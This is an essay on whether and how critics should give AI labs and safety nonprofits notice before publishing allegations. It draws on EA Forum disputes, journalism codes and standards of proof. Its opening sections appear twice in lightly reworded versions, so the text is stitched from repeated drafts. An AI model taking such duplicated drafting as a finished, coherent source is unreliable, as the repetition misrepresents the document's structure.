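# When to Publish Allegations Against AI Labs and Safety Organizations: Notice, Reply and Standards of Evidence

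## What counts as an allegation, and what the accused may be owed

Someone who learns something damaging about an AI company or AI safety nonprofit has to decide what to do with it before the organization has given its side. Say a former employee of a lab has an email suggesting that managers skipped a safety test the company told the public it had run. She can publish the email today, write to the company to ask whether the test took place, or tell the company what she is going to post and on which day, then wait for an answer. If she publishes at once and the test turns out to have run a week later under another name, she has harmed people for something they did not do, and many readers will never see the correction. If she writes to the company first, it learns that somebody has the email and may work out who.

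Newspapers, courts, universities and employment lawyers have all had to make versions of this choice. Critics of AI organizations often work outside those institutions, on websites where no editor decides when a piece is ready. Many of the disputes were among people connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and that has put much of its money and talent into AI safety. Its main discussion site is the EA Forum, which shares many readers with LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Members of both sites publish under real or invented names, and readers reply in the comments.

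### Allegations, disagreements and predictions

An allegation is a public claim of misconduct or serious misjudgment that would damage the accused's reputation if people read it without a response. This definition follows one that Jason, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, proposed in *Poll*, a 2025 post asking whether critics should warn organizations before criticizing them. Jason's definition covered criticism that could "reasonably be expected to materially damage" a reputation if it appeared without a response. A claim can be an allegation whether or not it is true, so an accurate account of fraud still counts. The critic's intent doesn't matter either, because the test is what effect a reasonable person would expect the post to have.

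British broadcasters apply a broader standard. The BBC's *Section 6 Fairness* normally gives people a right of reply when a programme alleges "wrongdoing, iniquity or incompetence" or makes a strong and damaging critique of someone identifiable. A documentary arguing that a safety organization's whole research program is worthless could fall under that rule even if it accused nobody of misconduct. Jason would generally exclude such a case as mere disagreement.

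A researcher who argues that a lab's method for controlling its models will fail is disagreeing with the lab, and readers can weigh her argument themselves. If she adds that the lab's managers know the method will fail and have told regulators otherwise, she is making an allegation, and readers need information that the managers have.

Criticism of a published report is harder to classify. Jason excluded responses to a fairly recent report or blog post from the poll because they continue a conversation the organization began. That is a sensible reason not to require critics to warn the organization, but a poor way to decide what counts as an allegation. Saying that a lab invented the data in its safety report is an allegation about its conduct, however recent the report is, whereas saying that the report contains an arithmetic error is a criticism of the work that anyone with the report can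 check.

Predictions about future conduct raise a different problem. If a critic writes that a company will drop its safety commitments as soon as they become expensive, there is no record to check, and the company can answer only with another promise. But most such predictions rest on a claim that the company has already done something, such as breaking an earlier commitment. That claim is the allegation, if there is one, and the critic can check it.

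### Three examples from 2025

A commenter under the poll asked Jason whether three awkward examples would count as criticism. Jason replied that whether a post is criticism and whether its author should have given notice are different questions, but admitted having no good way to fully separate them. Trying to separate them still makes the examples clearer.

The first concerned people who had left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, announced Mechanize with the Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The startup aims to fully automate the economy. Dyos (2025) recounted in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor, and that another user took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding frontier model development.

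Jason would not have asked these critics to give notice. Jason argued that people who found a company should expect comment on it, that a forum could not discuss events as they happened if its members had to wait for replies, and that there was "not much to prepare for". This seems right for most of the criticism. The view that automating all labor is dangerous is a disagreement, the fear that Mechanize will speed up the race between labs is a prediction, and "traitor" is a harsh judgment on a public career move. But the remark about Epoch's research implies that an organization with a reputation as a watchdog was helping the companies it watched. That fits the definition of an allegation, and Epoch's staff could have prepared an account of who used the research and on what terms.

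The second example was a re-analysis of a charity's published cost-effectiveness, with a result well below the bar, meaning the least good per dollar that its current funders will accept. The example is relevant to small AI safety organizations because they depend on grants in much the same way. Jason called this "possibly criticism" and would generally prefer that the critic give notice, but might well not blame one who didn't. The preference was stronger for a small charity than for a large one that can afford a polished analysis, and it grew with the number of gaps the critic had to fill with assumptions. I think the number of assumptions is the better guide, because the charity may have the actual figure wherever the critic assumed one.

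## What counts as an allegation, and what the accused may be owed

Someone who learns something damaging about an AI company or an AI safety nonprofit has to decide what to do with it before the organization has given its side. Suppose a former employee of a lab has an email suggesting that managers skipped a safety test the company told the public it had run. She can publish the email today, ask the company whether the test took place, or tell the company what she will post and on which day, then wait for an answer. If she publishes at once and the test turns out to have run a week later under another name, she has harmed people for something they did not do, and many readers will never see the correction. If she writes to the company first, it learns that somebody has the email and may work out who.

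Newspapers, courts, universities and employment lawyers have all had to make versions of this choice. Critics of AI organizations often work outside those institutions, on websites where no editor decides when a piece is ready. Many of the disputes were among people connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and talent into AI safety. Its main discussion site is the EA Forum, where Toby Tremlett of the Centre for Effective Altruism is product lead. LessWrong, an older forum about reasoning and AI, shares many of its readers. Members of both sites publish under real or invented names, and readers answer in the comments.

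### Allegations, disagreements and predictions

An allegation is a public claim of misconduct or serious misjudgment that could "reasonably be expected to materially damage" the accused's reputation if people read it without a response. Jason, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, proposed this test for criticism in *Poll*, a 2025 post asking whether critics should warn organizations before criticizing them. The claim can be true or false, so an accurate account of fraud is an allegation just as an invented one is. The critic also need not mean any harm, because the test is what a reasonable person would expect the post to do.

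British broadcasters use a broader standard. Under the BBC's *Section 6 Fairness*, people normally get a right of reply when a programme alleges "wrongdoing, iniquity or incompetence" or contains a strong and damaging critique of someone identifiable. A documentary arguing that a safety organization's whole research program is worthless could fall under that rule without accusing anybody of misconduct. Jason would generally exclude such a case as mere disagreement.

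Disagreement is usually easy to recognize. A researcher who argues that a lab's method for controlling its models will fail is disagreeing with the lab, and readers can weigh the argument themselves. If she adds that the lab's managers know the method will fail and have told regulators it will work, she has made an allegation, and the managers have information that readers need to judge it.

Criticism of a published report is harder to classify. Jason excluded responses to fairly recent reports or blog posts from the poll because they continue a conversation someone else began. That is a sensible reason not to require a warning, but a poor way to decide what counts as an allegation. A claim that a lab invented the data in its safety report is an allegation even if the report came out yesterday, because it is about the lab's conduct. A claim that the report contains an arithmetic error is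 about the work, and anyone with the report can check it.

When a critic predicts that a company will drop its safety commitments as soon as they become expensive, there is no record to consult, and the company can answer only with another promise. Many such predictions, though, rest on a claim about what the company has already done ("it broke its last commitment"). That claim is the allegation, if there is one, and the critic can check it.

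### Three examples from 2025

A commenter under the poll asked Jason whether three awkward examples would count as criticism. Jason replied that whether a post is criticism and whether its author should have given notice are separate questions, but admitted having no good way to separate them fully. Trying to separate them does make the examples clearer.

One allegation concerned people who had left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, announced Mechanize, a startup that aims to fully automate the economy, with the Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor, and that another person online took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding frontier model development.

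Jason would not have asked these critics to give notice. Jason argued that people who found a company should expect comment on it, that a forum whose members had to wait for replies could not discuss events as they happened, and that there was "not much to prepare for". The last point seems right for most of the criticism. The view that automating all labor is dangerous is a disagreement, and the fear that Mechanize will speed up the race between labs is a prediction. "Traitor" is a harsh judgment on a career move that everyone could see. But the remark about Epoch's research implies that a supposed watchdog was helping the companies it watched, which fits the definition of an allegation. Epoch's staff could have prepared an account of who used the research and on what terms.

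The commenter also asked about a re-analysis of a charity's published cost-effectiveness that puts the charity well below its funders' bar, meaning the least good per dollar that they will accept. The example is relevant to small AI safety organizations because they depend on grants in much the same way. Jason called this "possibly criticism" and would generally prefer notice, but might well not blame a critic who gave none. His preference was stronger for a small charity than for a large one that can afford a polished analysis, and it grew with the number of gaps the critic had to fill by assumption. The number of assumptions is arguably a better guide to when to give notice than the charity's size, because the charity may have the actual figure for each one. Jason also worried that charities will publish less detail if the community backs critics who leave no chance for a simultaneous reply.

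Whether criticism of published figures counts as an allegation can depend on how the critic frames it. In February 2025, *Sinergia (ACE Top Charity) Makes False Claims About Helping Millions of Animals* (VettedCauses, 2025) disputed the figures of an animal charity that had just received a $3.3 million grant. A post saying only that the charity's estimates were too high would have been criticism of a report. But "makes false claims" invites readers to conclude that the staff are dishonest, which makes the post an allegation regardless of the arithmetic behind it. Sinergia's full response appeared on the forum 29 days later and scored 104, against 23 for the original post. Readers did notice the response, but the scores cannot show how many of those who read the original post in February saw the response in March.

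The remaining example was about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On March 30, 2025, the pseudonymous user burner2 (2025) objected, in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, to remarks in *Wired* by the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and an early employee, Amanda Askell, that seemed to play down Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. The commenter asked Jason to imagine the same complaint with no article to prompt it.

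Jason agreed that this was criticism but saw no need for notice. He argued that Anthropic is not an EA organization, that its executives were speaking for a multi-billion-dollar corporation, and that they were never going to come to the forum to defend themselves. Those points bear on what the critic owes them, but accusing named people of a lack of candor is still an allegation. Expecting no response is also a weak excuse for not giving notice, because a critic who has not asked is only guessing, and asking takes one email. A better reason for leniency is that the complaint rested on published statements that readers could compare for themselves. Even then, an answer might have helped, since a magazine prints a few sentences from a long interview and the speaker may know what came before and after them.

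### Five things that people confuse

Once a claim counts as an allegation, people argue about whether the critic "reached out", which can mean several different things. The case of the former employee with the email can illustrate them.

A critic gives *advance notice* if she tells the company what she will allege and when: "On Thursday I will publish a post saying that you skipped the March test." This doesn't commit her to doing anything with the company's answer, and the notice can be as short as an hour. Jason therefore asked voters about "meaningful" notice, long enough for a reply to appear alongside the criticism. The critic would not have to give the organization all the time it wanted, discuss the draft or change it.

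An *opportunity to comment* is advance notice with enough time to answer and a commitment to consider or report the reply. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, says in *Section Seven* (2017) of its code that people a programme accuses should normally get "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". Under the BBC's *Guidance* (2025), programme makers should normally describe the allegations in enough detail for an informed answer, tell the accused what the programme is and when it will go out, and set a deadline. They need not hand over the evidence, so the former employee's email could be described to the accused without sending a copy that might identify her.

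Readers often cannot tell how much of an opportunity the accused had to reply. Dyos noted that Besiroglu and Mechanize "did not immediately respond" to *Fortune*, a standard phrase that could describe a wait of twenty minutes or three days.

*Checking facts with the accused* means asking questions whose answers could change the story. The former employee might ask the company's press office whether the March test ran, weeks before she has decided to write anything. The BBC lists help with fact-checking among the benefits of seeking a reply, and in practice one message often serves both purposes. But a neutral question doesn't warn the company that an accusation is coming. Sending a finished draft an hour before publication does warn it, but does little to check the facts.

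The accused are not owed *consent*, meaning that a publisher does not need their permission to publish. Channel 4, the British broadcaster, tells producers to offer those they accuse a chance to respond, but not to give anyone the right to decide what goes in. If a broadcaster lets a contributor preview a programme, Ofcom wants it to make clear whether that person can change anything. Under the BBC's guidance, a refusal to reply should not normally stop the broadcast, though the programme should usually mention it. British codes use the word "consent" for a person's agreement to take part, and an executive who refuses an interview cannot block the programme by doing so.

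Much of the resistance to giving notice comes from confusing it with asking for consent. An organization that receives a draft may treat it as the start of a negotiation, and critics who have been through one, or heard about one, conclude that it is safer to send nothing. Critics can address this by saying in the first message that the publication date does not depend on the organization's agreement.

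A *right of reply after publication* is the accused's claim to have an answer published once the allegation is out. This is easy to provide on the EA Forum or LessWrong, where the accused can usually comment within minutes. It is harder to make the reply as prominent as the allegation. The BBC normally wants both in the same programme or article, and a comment posted a month later, under a post that has dropped off the front page, is much less prominent than that. The term is also ambiguous, because the BBC uses "right of reply" for the approach it makes before broadcast. A blogger who claims to have offered one may mean a week's warning beforehand or an open comment box afterwards.

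### Who accuses, and who has to answer

What a critic can reasonably offer depends on who the critic is. Insiders have the best access to documents and the most to lose, since the employer may be able to work out from a detailed warning which of a dozen people has been talking. Former staff no longer risk dismissal, but they may have signed non-disparagement agreements or need a reference from the company. Reporters have the support of editors and lawyers and can question a company without revealing their source. Outside evaluators, such as groups that rate charities or test AI models, often work from public material, and then giving notice exposes no source. Evaluators who rely on access granted by the organization can lose it. Rivals gain from the damage itself, so their evidence deserves a harder look, though a rival may also be the only outsider who understands what went wrong.

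The accused differ in how quickly they can reply. The BBC expects a large corporation with a sizeable press operation to answer faster than an individual or a small business with a few employees. A frontier lab has staff whose job is to reply to hostile questions. Jason asked voters to picture an organization with about seven full-time staff, a realistic size for a safety organization. In an organization that small, the director who must write the reply may also be the person accused, and the colleague who kept the records may be on holiday. Another commenter pointed out that replying to criticism is substantial work for a team like that. The time allowed for a reply was a central grievance in the 2023 dispute over Nonlinear, a small organization in the AI safety community.

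Allegations also harm labs and safety organizations differently. Most of a lab's customers will never read the EA Forum, but a safety organization may get nearly all of its grants and applicants from people who do. In one afternoon, a post there can reach nearly everyone the organization depends on, before its staff have found the emails they need to respond.

A small organization needs more time to answer than a lab does, but either can use that time against a critic or source. A lab can do more with it, such as having lawyers pursue the critic, searching its systems for the source, or briefing a friendly reporter first. A seven-person nonprofit can seldom afford a lawsuit, but its director may know every other employer in the field and could retaliate against a junior researcher by speaking privately to those employers.

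## How strong the evidence should be before publication

The former employee with the email has some reason to think her old employer skipped a safety test. But the email might have an innocent meaning, and she has to decide whether this one document is enough to publish. Courts also have to act on evidence that could mislead them. They use standards of proof, which are rules for how well supported a claim must be before somebody acts on it.

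### From suspicion to proof

*Suspicion* is the weakest standard. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), the philosopher Lewis Ross gives the example of British police, who need only reasonable grounds for suspicion to stop and search someone. A person can suspect something without believing it. An email saying that a test "didn't happen in March" supports a suspicion that the test never happened, even though the sender may have meant that it happened in April.

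*Reasonable belief* is a higher standard. It requires that the employee actually thinks the lab skipped the test and that a sensible person with the same information could think so too. She may still be wrong, and whistleblower laws often protect her if she is.

Civil courts generally use the *balance of probabilities*. *Lessons in mathematics*, by Chief Justice Niall of Victoria (2025), puts this standard at more than 50%, but says that judges do not calculate whether it has been met and that they look for stronger evidence when an allegation is more serious. Many American universities apply the same standard, called "preponderance of the evidence", in misconduct cases.

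*Clear and convincing evidence* makes a claim highly probable. American courts, for instance, require it before permanently ending a parent's rights to a child.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. People who quantify this standard often put it at about 90%, and Ross cites surveys of judges that give roughly the same figure. *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Doesn't Exist* (Allen and Elliott-Smith, 2026) argues that the standard can be known only as something that emerges from the workings of the criminal justice system. If this is right, a blogger cannot simply adopt the standard, because a blogger has no jury, cross-examination or court of appeal.

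An allegation often depends on several facts all being true, and a writer who checks them one at a time can publish something improbable. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) discuss a family case in which a nurse reported that someone had turned off an oxygen supply. The nurse might have been mistaken, a student nurse might have turned it off by accident, or the mother might have done it deliberately. Mostyn, the judge, considered the nurse's report first and accepted it on "the barest balance of probability", despite serious concerns that he might be wrong.

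A finding that is only more likely than not is weak support for a further finding. Suppose a former employee thinks it 60% likely that a lab skipped a test and, if it did, 60% likely that the managers knew this when they told the public otherwise. Both probabilities are above 50%, but the probability that the managers lied is only 36%. On the balance of probabilities, she could publish that the lab skipped the test, but not that the managers lied about it.

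### Why the standard depends on the harm

Ross explains standards of proof as a tradeoff between two kinds of error. A stricter standard convicts fewer innocent people but lets more guilty people go free. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better "that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer", and Ross notes that this ratio implies a threshold of about a 90% probability of guilt.

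Let *p* be the probability that an allegation is true, *F* the harm of publishing it if it is false, and *S* the harm of staying silent if it is true. Publishing does less expected harm than silence when *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently, when the odds of truth, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than *F*/*S*. If publishing a false allegation is ten times as bad as failing to publish a true one, the writer needs odds above 10 to 1, or a probability above about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, any probability above 50% is enough.

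The same email can be enough evidence for one post and too little for another. A post asking whether anyone knows when the lab ran its March test does limited harm if the test turns out to have run in April. A post that names the manager responsible, calls her a liar and urges other employers not to hire her could end her career, and a correction may not restore it. A mistaken post on the EA Forum can also do far more harm to a small safety organization than to a frontier lab. Staying silent does more harm when people are about to take jobs with the accused, or when the lab is about to release the model it allegedly didn't test.

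For people who think AI could cause a catastrophe, staying silent about a careless lab might contribute to disaster, so *S* becomes enormous and the formula justifies accusations based on almost no evidence. A similar problem arises in criminal law. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that courts underrate the harm done by guilty people they release, and at one point suggested convicting at around 65% confidence. Ross replies that if crime were bad enough, the same argument would justify imprisoning people on mere suspicion.

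Ross responds by separating blame from the management of risk. It can be acceptable to quarantine someone who has a 50% chance of carrying a deadly disease because quarantine, unlike conviction, doesn't imply that the person did anything wrong. Ross therefore thinks that harsher punishment is a reason to want stronger evidence, but that the danger of letting a guilty person go is not a reason to accept weaker evidence.

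A modest probability that an AI lab skipped a test could justify asking a regulator to look into it or delaying a partnership with the lab, but not publicly accusing a named manager of fraud. This distinction is useful but hard to maintain in public, because many readers will take "don't rely on this lab's safety report" as an accusation however carefully the writer words it.

### Publishing at 25%

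Some people in the AI safety community would publish well before a claim is more likely true than false. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong and investigated Nonlinear in 2023, wrote that if he gave a terrible accusation a 25% chance of being true, he would be more likely to say so than to "wait until it's like 90% or something". He was describing his general attitude, and in his post about Nonlinear he repeatedly called claims credible.

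There is a decent case for publishing an allegation that has only a 25% chance of being true. Someone deciding whether to move abroad to work for an organization would want to know about a one-in-four chance of serious mistreatment. Publication may also bring out people who know more, and their evidence could move the probability to 5% or 80% within days. A writer who gives a number also tells readers how unsure she is, which a newspaper's "sources allege" does not. Under the formula, publishing at 25% makes sense if staying silent about a true accusation is at least three times as bad as publishing a false one.

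But if Pace's 25% is well calibrated, three out of four accusations published at that level of confidence are false. Readers will probably do more than a quarter as much harm to the people falsely accused as they would to someone they thought guilty. Ross draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that blame is all or nothing. A parent who knows that one of two children made a mess, but not which, doesn't half-blame each child. She waits until she knows enough to believe that a particular child did it. Readers can take some precautions in response to a 25% accusation, but they can't partially blame the accused.

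When an allegation is published with an estimate of how likely it is to be true, many readers will probably treat it as true and forget the number. They can also easily leave the number out when they repeat the story. Even a formal acquittal leaves suspicion behind, as Ross points out, because employers and acquaintances assume the accusation had some basis. For centuries Scottish courts could return a verdict of "not proven", which let the accused go without quite clearing them. Some older European courts went further and gave reduced sentences, which could include exile, to people they were only partly convinced were guilty. A community does something similar, but without a trial, when it stops inviting someone to its events because of an accusation given a 25% chance of being true.

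*Effective Aspersions* (2023), a critique of the Nonlinear investigation by an outsider to the EA community, rejects Pace's approach altogether. It argues that people who repeat an accusation are responsible for it even if they name their source and admit their doubts, and libel law often applies a similar rule. It cites a community inquiry into the organizer of a rationalist meetup as a better model. The investigators reported the allegations they could support and, at the organizer's request, did not repeat the others.

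Defenders of early publication answer that accusations can spread even if nobody publishes them. According to *Effective Aspersions*, two former Nonlinear employees began telling people in effective altruism about their complaints in mid-2022 and asked the Centre for Effective Altruism not to tell Nonlinear. As the story spread, some organizations began to limit Nonlinear's opportunities, and the Centre stopped inviting it to present at conferences. Nonlinear could hardly rebut claims that people were keeping from it. Oliver Habryka, Pace's colleague at Lightcone, which maintains LessWrong, said Pace's post was meant to bring evidence that was already circulating into the open so that people could refute it.

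This is a serious point, because a private rumor can do much of the damage of a callout post with none of the scrutiny. *Effective Aspersions* objects that Pace also passed judgment by predicting that Nonlinear would probably harm future employees. More generally, the argument supports telling the accused what people are saying, and an email does that without also telling several thousand other people. Sources who fear retaliation may forbid the email. But once they have agreed to publication, the accused will find out anyway, and the remaining disagreement is about how much earlier to tell them.

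### What a second source or a reply is worth

A writer can use odds to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their confidence in a claim. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The writer multiplies the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the writer starts with a 10% probability that the lab skipped the March test, because about one in ten labs in its position would have. A former engineer then tells her that the lab skipped it. Engineers sometimes misremember or bear grudges, but she judges that she would be six times as likely to hear this account if it were true than if it were false. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%, so even with one credible source the claim is still more likely false than true.

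Suppose a second engineer, from another team, independently noticed that nobody had booked the test machines that month. If this account is as strong as the first, the odds rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. If he instead mostly heard the story from the first engineer, he would be almost as likely to repeat it if it were false as if it were true. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, his account raises the writer's estimate from 40% to only 44%.

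| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One engineer's account | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The same, plus an independent second account | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| The same, plus a second account that mostly repeats the first | 7.2 to 9 | 44% |
| One engineer's account, plus a test log from the lab | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A writer can easily mistake repetition for confirmation in a field where people share offices, houses and former employers. If five people had heard the story from the first engineer and she counted each as an independent source, she would put the claim's probability above 99.9% based on one person's memory. She can avoid this by asking every source how they know, who told them and when. *Effective Aspersions* makes a related complaint about the Nonlinear investigation. It notes that most of the central claims concerned times when only five people were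 present, so even a thousand hours of checking could do little to test them unless the investigator heard properly from all five.

The probability that an accusation is true before the evidence is considered matters as much as the sources. If that probability is 10%, the accusation becomes more likely true than false only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. If it is 1%, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely. This may be partly why judges want stronger evidence for grave allegations, since grave misconduct is often rare. But it isn't always rare, as Ross observes of sexual assault, and a writer shouldn't assume that labs seldom exaggerate their safety work just because doing so would be bad.

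The last row of the table returns to the single source. The writer, who puts the probability that the accusation is true at 40%, asks the lab about the March test, and the lab sends a dated log showing that it ran. The log isn't conclusive, because the lab could have altered it or sent the log of a different test. If she is six times as likely to receive such a log when the accusation is false, the odds fall from 6:9 to 1:9, which returns her to the 10% she started with before the engineer spoke to her. Even with two independent sources, the log would lower her estimate from 80% to 40%.

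The lab's reply is therefore evidence, just as the engineer's account is, and a writer who publishes without asking for it leaves out the people best placed to know. A bare denial is weak evidence, since labs deny accusations whether or not they are guilty. The writer needs the lab to provide something that would be hard to produce if the accusation were true.

A lab's failure to reply can also be evidence, depending on how long it had. Suppose that in a week an innocent lab has a 60% chance of finding a log that clears it, and a guilty lab has a 10% chance of producing something that looks like one. If the week passes and no log arrives, the probability that the accusation is true rises from 40% to 60%. If the lab has only an hour, those chances might be 6% and 1%. Silence then raises the probability from 40% to about 41%, so the writer has learned almost nothing by asking for comment.

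If the 40% estimate is right, waiting the week gives her that chance of seeing a log that makes her accusation probably false. She would have to be very confident in her source, or very worried about delay, to publish without waiting.

### When the writer looked only for bad news

How a writer searches for sources affects how much weight their accounts deserve. Pace told readers at the top of his post that much of his information came from a search for negative information about Nonlinear's founders, not from an attempt at a balanced picture. *Effective Aspersions* criticizes readers for treating this disclosure as a mark of honesty rather than a warning. The disclosure was honest, but readers still had to work out how much to discount what followed.

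The discount can be very large. Suppose each former colleague has a 60% chance of describing something bad if the organization mistreats its staff, and a 10% chance if it doesn't, because every workplace has some unhappy departures. A complaint from one former colleague, picked at random, then has a likelihood ratio of 6, like the engineer's account.

But suppose the writer contacts fifteen former colleagues and reports only that she found a complaint. With a search that wide, she would almost certainly find one at a bad organization and would have about a 79% chance of finding one at a good organization. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3, so a reader who began at 10% should move only to about 12%. The complaint may be just as vivid and sincere as before, but it has lost most of its value as evidence because the writer would probably have found one even at a good organization.

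Readers could judge the organization much better if they knew how many of the fifteen complained. On the same assumptions, and if the fifteen speak independently, five or more complaints count against the organization and four or fewer count in its favor. A writer who has run a one-sided search can therefore correct some of the bias by saying how many people she contacted and how many had nothing bad to report. People who decline to talk complicate the count, because some have nothing to say while others are afraid or have signed non-disparagement agreements. Treating them all as satisfied would be as misleading as leaving them out.

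As another correction, Pace suggested that readers imagine the worst credible material that a hostile search of an organization would turn up, then change their minds only to the extent that the actual material is worse or better. The advice is sound for claims that few organizations would face, however hard someone looked. A manager's order to delete test records is damning even if the writer went through ten thousand emails to find it. The advice is hard to follow for complaints about pay, living arrangements or an unpleasant boss, because hardly any reader knows what a hostile search of an ordinary small nonprofit would find.

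A reply from the accused is also more valuable when the writer has collected evidence only against them, because they have a strong motive to supply what she left out. If she gives them no time to reply, nobody will have looked for the evidence that would prove her wrong.

### Anonymous accusers

Readers judge a source partly by its identity, which anonymity hides. In 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega began publishing a series, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The first two critiques covered Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety, and Conjecture, a London startup that had raised about $10 million from investors to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

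Omega was more careful than many named critics. It showed Redwood a draft of its post about Redwood and thanked Redwood for corrections. Omega later estimated that the post took at least 50 hours of work, and said that with more time it would have shown the final version to reviewers outside Redwood, who would have caught mistakes. For its next post, Omega asked several experienced alignment researchers for feedback, showed Conjecture the draft and included Conjecture's response.

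The Conjecture post criticized the company's published research as poor. The authors' anonymity matters less for this criticism, because readers can judge the research themselves. But the post also said, based partly on sources who had asked for confidentiality, that Conjecture had misrepresented itself to outside parties, including people in government. The authors gave no further details of those incidents, acknowledged that it was "difficult for Conjecture to substantively address these concerns", and suggested that readers ask around.

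Conjecture saw the draft, but the charge about its honesty was too vague to check against records. The lab in the worked example, accused of skipping the March test, could look for the March log. Conjecture was accused of misleading unnamed officials at an unspecified meeting, so it could only deny the charge, and a denial hardly changes the probability that a charge is true. Seeing the draft therefore gave Conjecture a real opportunity to answer the criticism of its research but very little opportunity to answer the charge about its honesty. Yet the post recommended that Conjecture receive no more funding until it had dealt with the concerns it raised, a recommendation that by the earlier reasoning called for fairly strong evidence.

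One forum user objected to the arrangement and called for Omega to disclose its members' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest immediately. The user appealed to the accused's right to face an accuser, and pointed out that Omega itself had warned readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. The user did not accuse Omega of bad faith, but argued that a dishonest rival trying to do damage would behave in much the same way. Another reader, more sympathetic to Omega, complained only that because the authors, sources and officials were all anonymous, readers could not judge the claims by anyone's track record.

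The narrower complaint is more convincing. A newspaper's readers don't know who a confidential source is, but a named reporter and usually an editor do, and they will suffer if the story proves false. When the author is anonymous too, readers can't tell whether three confidential sources are three people or one person's story passed along twice, or whether the author works for a competitor. A sensible reader should therefore give the claims a likelihood ratio closer to 1, even if Omega's members had evidence that would have persuaded anyone who saw it.

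The argument for anonymity is that some true criticism would never appear without it. AI safety is a small field, and a critic may later need a grant or a job from the people she criticized, or from their friends. The user who objected to Omega apparently used a throwaway account, and a commenter remarked that if people were afraid to criticize even an anonymous group under their own names, Omega's caution looked justified. The user saw no inconsistency and offered to be verified if the forum set up a procedure.

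The user had in mind a small panel of trusted people from different organizations, who would check anonymous critics' credentials and conflicts of interest without publishing their names. The panel could also ask how many of the sources had seen the events themselves, which would help readers more than the critics' names would. But each additional person who knows a critic's identity might reveal it, and in a field this small the panelists may well be friends or colleagues of the accused.

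Anonymous authors can do part of a panel's job themselves by privately giving the accused enough detail to test a claim. Omega's sources, for example, might have agreed to let Conjecture know the month of a meeting or what someone had claimed there. If even that would expose a source, the accused cannot test the claim, and the authors have to find other support for it or say less.

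## Opportunity to comment: what journalism codes and libel law require

A writer who asks the accused for a response must decide how much to tell them and how long to wait. Journalism codes cover these choices, but their requirements differ. British broadcasters must normally let people respond before accusing them of wrongdoing, while British newspapers have no general duty to ask. None of the main codes specifies how many days to wait.

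### What the codes require

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, tells reporters to "diligently seek subjects of news coverage" to let them respond to criticism or allegations of wrongdoing. This wording comes from a revision of the society's ethics code, which ASBPE's *SPJ uses 17 factors in revised ethics code* (2014) reprinted for business editors. The code is voluntary, and the society cannot make anyone publish a correction.

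Ofcom's code covers British broadcasters. Many British newspapers have signed contracts with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which enforces the Editors' Code. The BBC also has its own Editorial Guidelines, which, according to Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026), incorporate Ofcom's code and go further in some areas.

| Code | Before publication | After publication | Room for exceptions |
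|---|---|---|---|
| SPJ code | Seek out the subjects of a story so they can respond | Keep updating and correcting the story | Voluntary throughout |
| BBC Editorial Guidelines | Normally offer a reply to allegations and to strong, damaging critiques | Complaints go to the BBC first, then to Ofcom | Legal, ethical or safety reasons, with a senior editor's approval |
| Ofcom Broadcasting Code, 7.11 | Normally give the accused a timely chance to respond | Ofcom can order the broadcaster to air or publish a summary of its ruling | An omission is a breach only if it causes unfairness |
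| Editors' Code, clause 1 | Take care over accuracy | Correct significant errors promptly, and give a fair chance to reply to them when reasonably called for | None for stories in the public interest |

Ofcom classes 7.11 as a "practice to be followed", though people often call it a rule. The binding rule is 7.1, which forbids unfair treatment. A broadcaster might therefore avoid censure without contacting an AI lab if it fairly reported a statement the lab had already issued. It could also break the rule after contacting the lab, by leaving out the most important facts in the lab's reply.

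Until recently, Ofcom could give only a non-binding opinion on the BBC's web articles. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in November, sets out how it will apply its fairness rules to the BBC's online material, including written articles and BBC social media posts. The July draft kept the wording of 7.11 but replaced "programme" with "online material". The BBC now has much the same duty to seek a response when it accuses a safety organization of misconduct in a web article as it would in a documentary, but a newspaper that publishes the same accusation on its own website does not have that duty.

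The "fair opportunity to reply" in the Editors' Code applies only to what a newspaper has already published, as Alice Gould explained on IPSO's behalf in *Do journalists have to contact people before they publish a story*. People sometimes mistake it for a duty to seek comment before publication. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee argues in *The Editors' Codebook* (2026) that compulsory notice would be impractical and often unnecessary, and could jeopardize legitimate investigations. A newspaper that can show its story is true is unlikely to breach the code by not seeking comment first.

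Most papers can't be sure of showing that, and IPSO's rulings suggest that taking care often requires asking for comment. In 2015 the *Daily Telegraph* reported a leaked government memo, according to which Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, had privately said she would rather see David Cameron win the general election. Two well-placed sources confirmed that the memo was genuine, and the paper argued that it had no obligation to ask Sturgeon for comment. IPSO upheld the complaint because the paper had reported the memo's contents as fact, although the memo was at best a second-hand account of a week-old conversation and the sources could not vouch for what was in it. The former employee's email about the March test has the same weakness.

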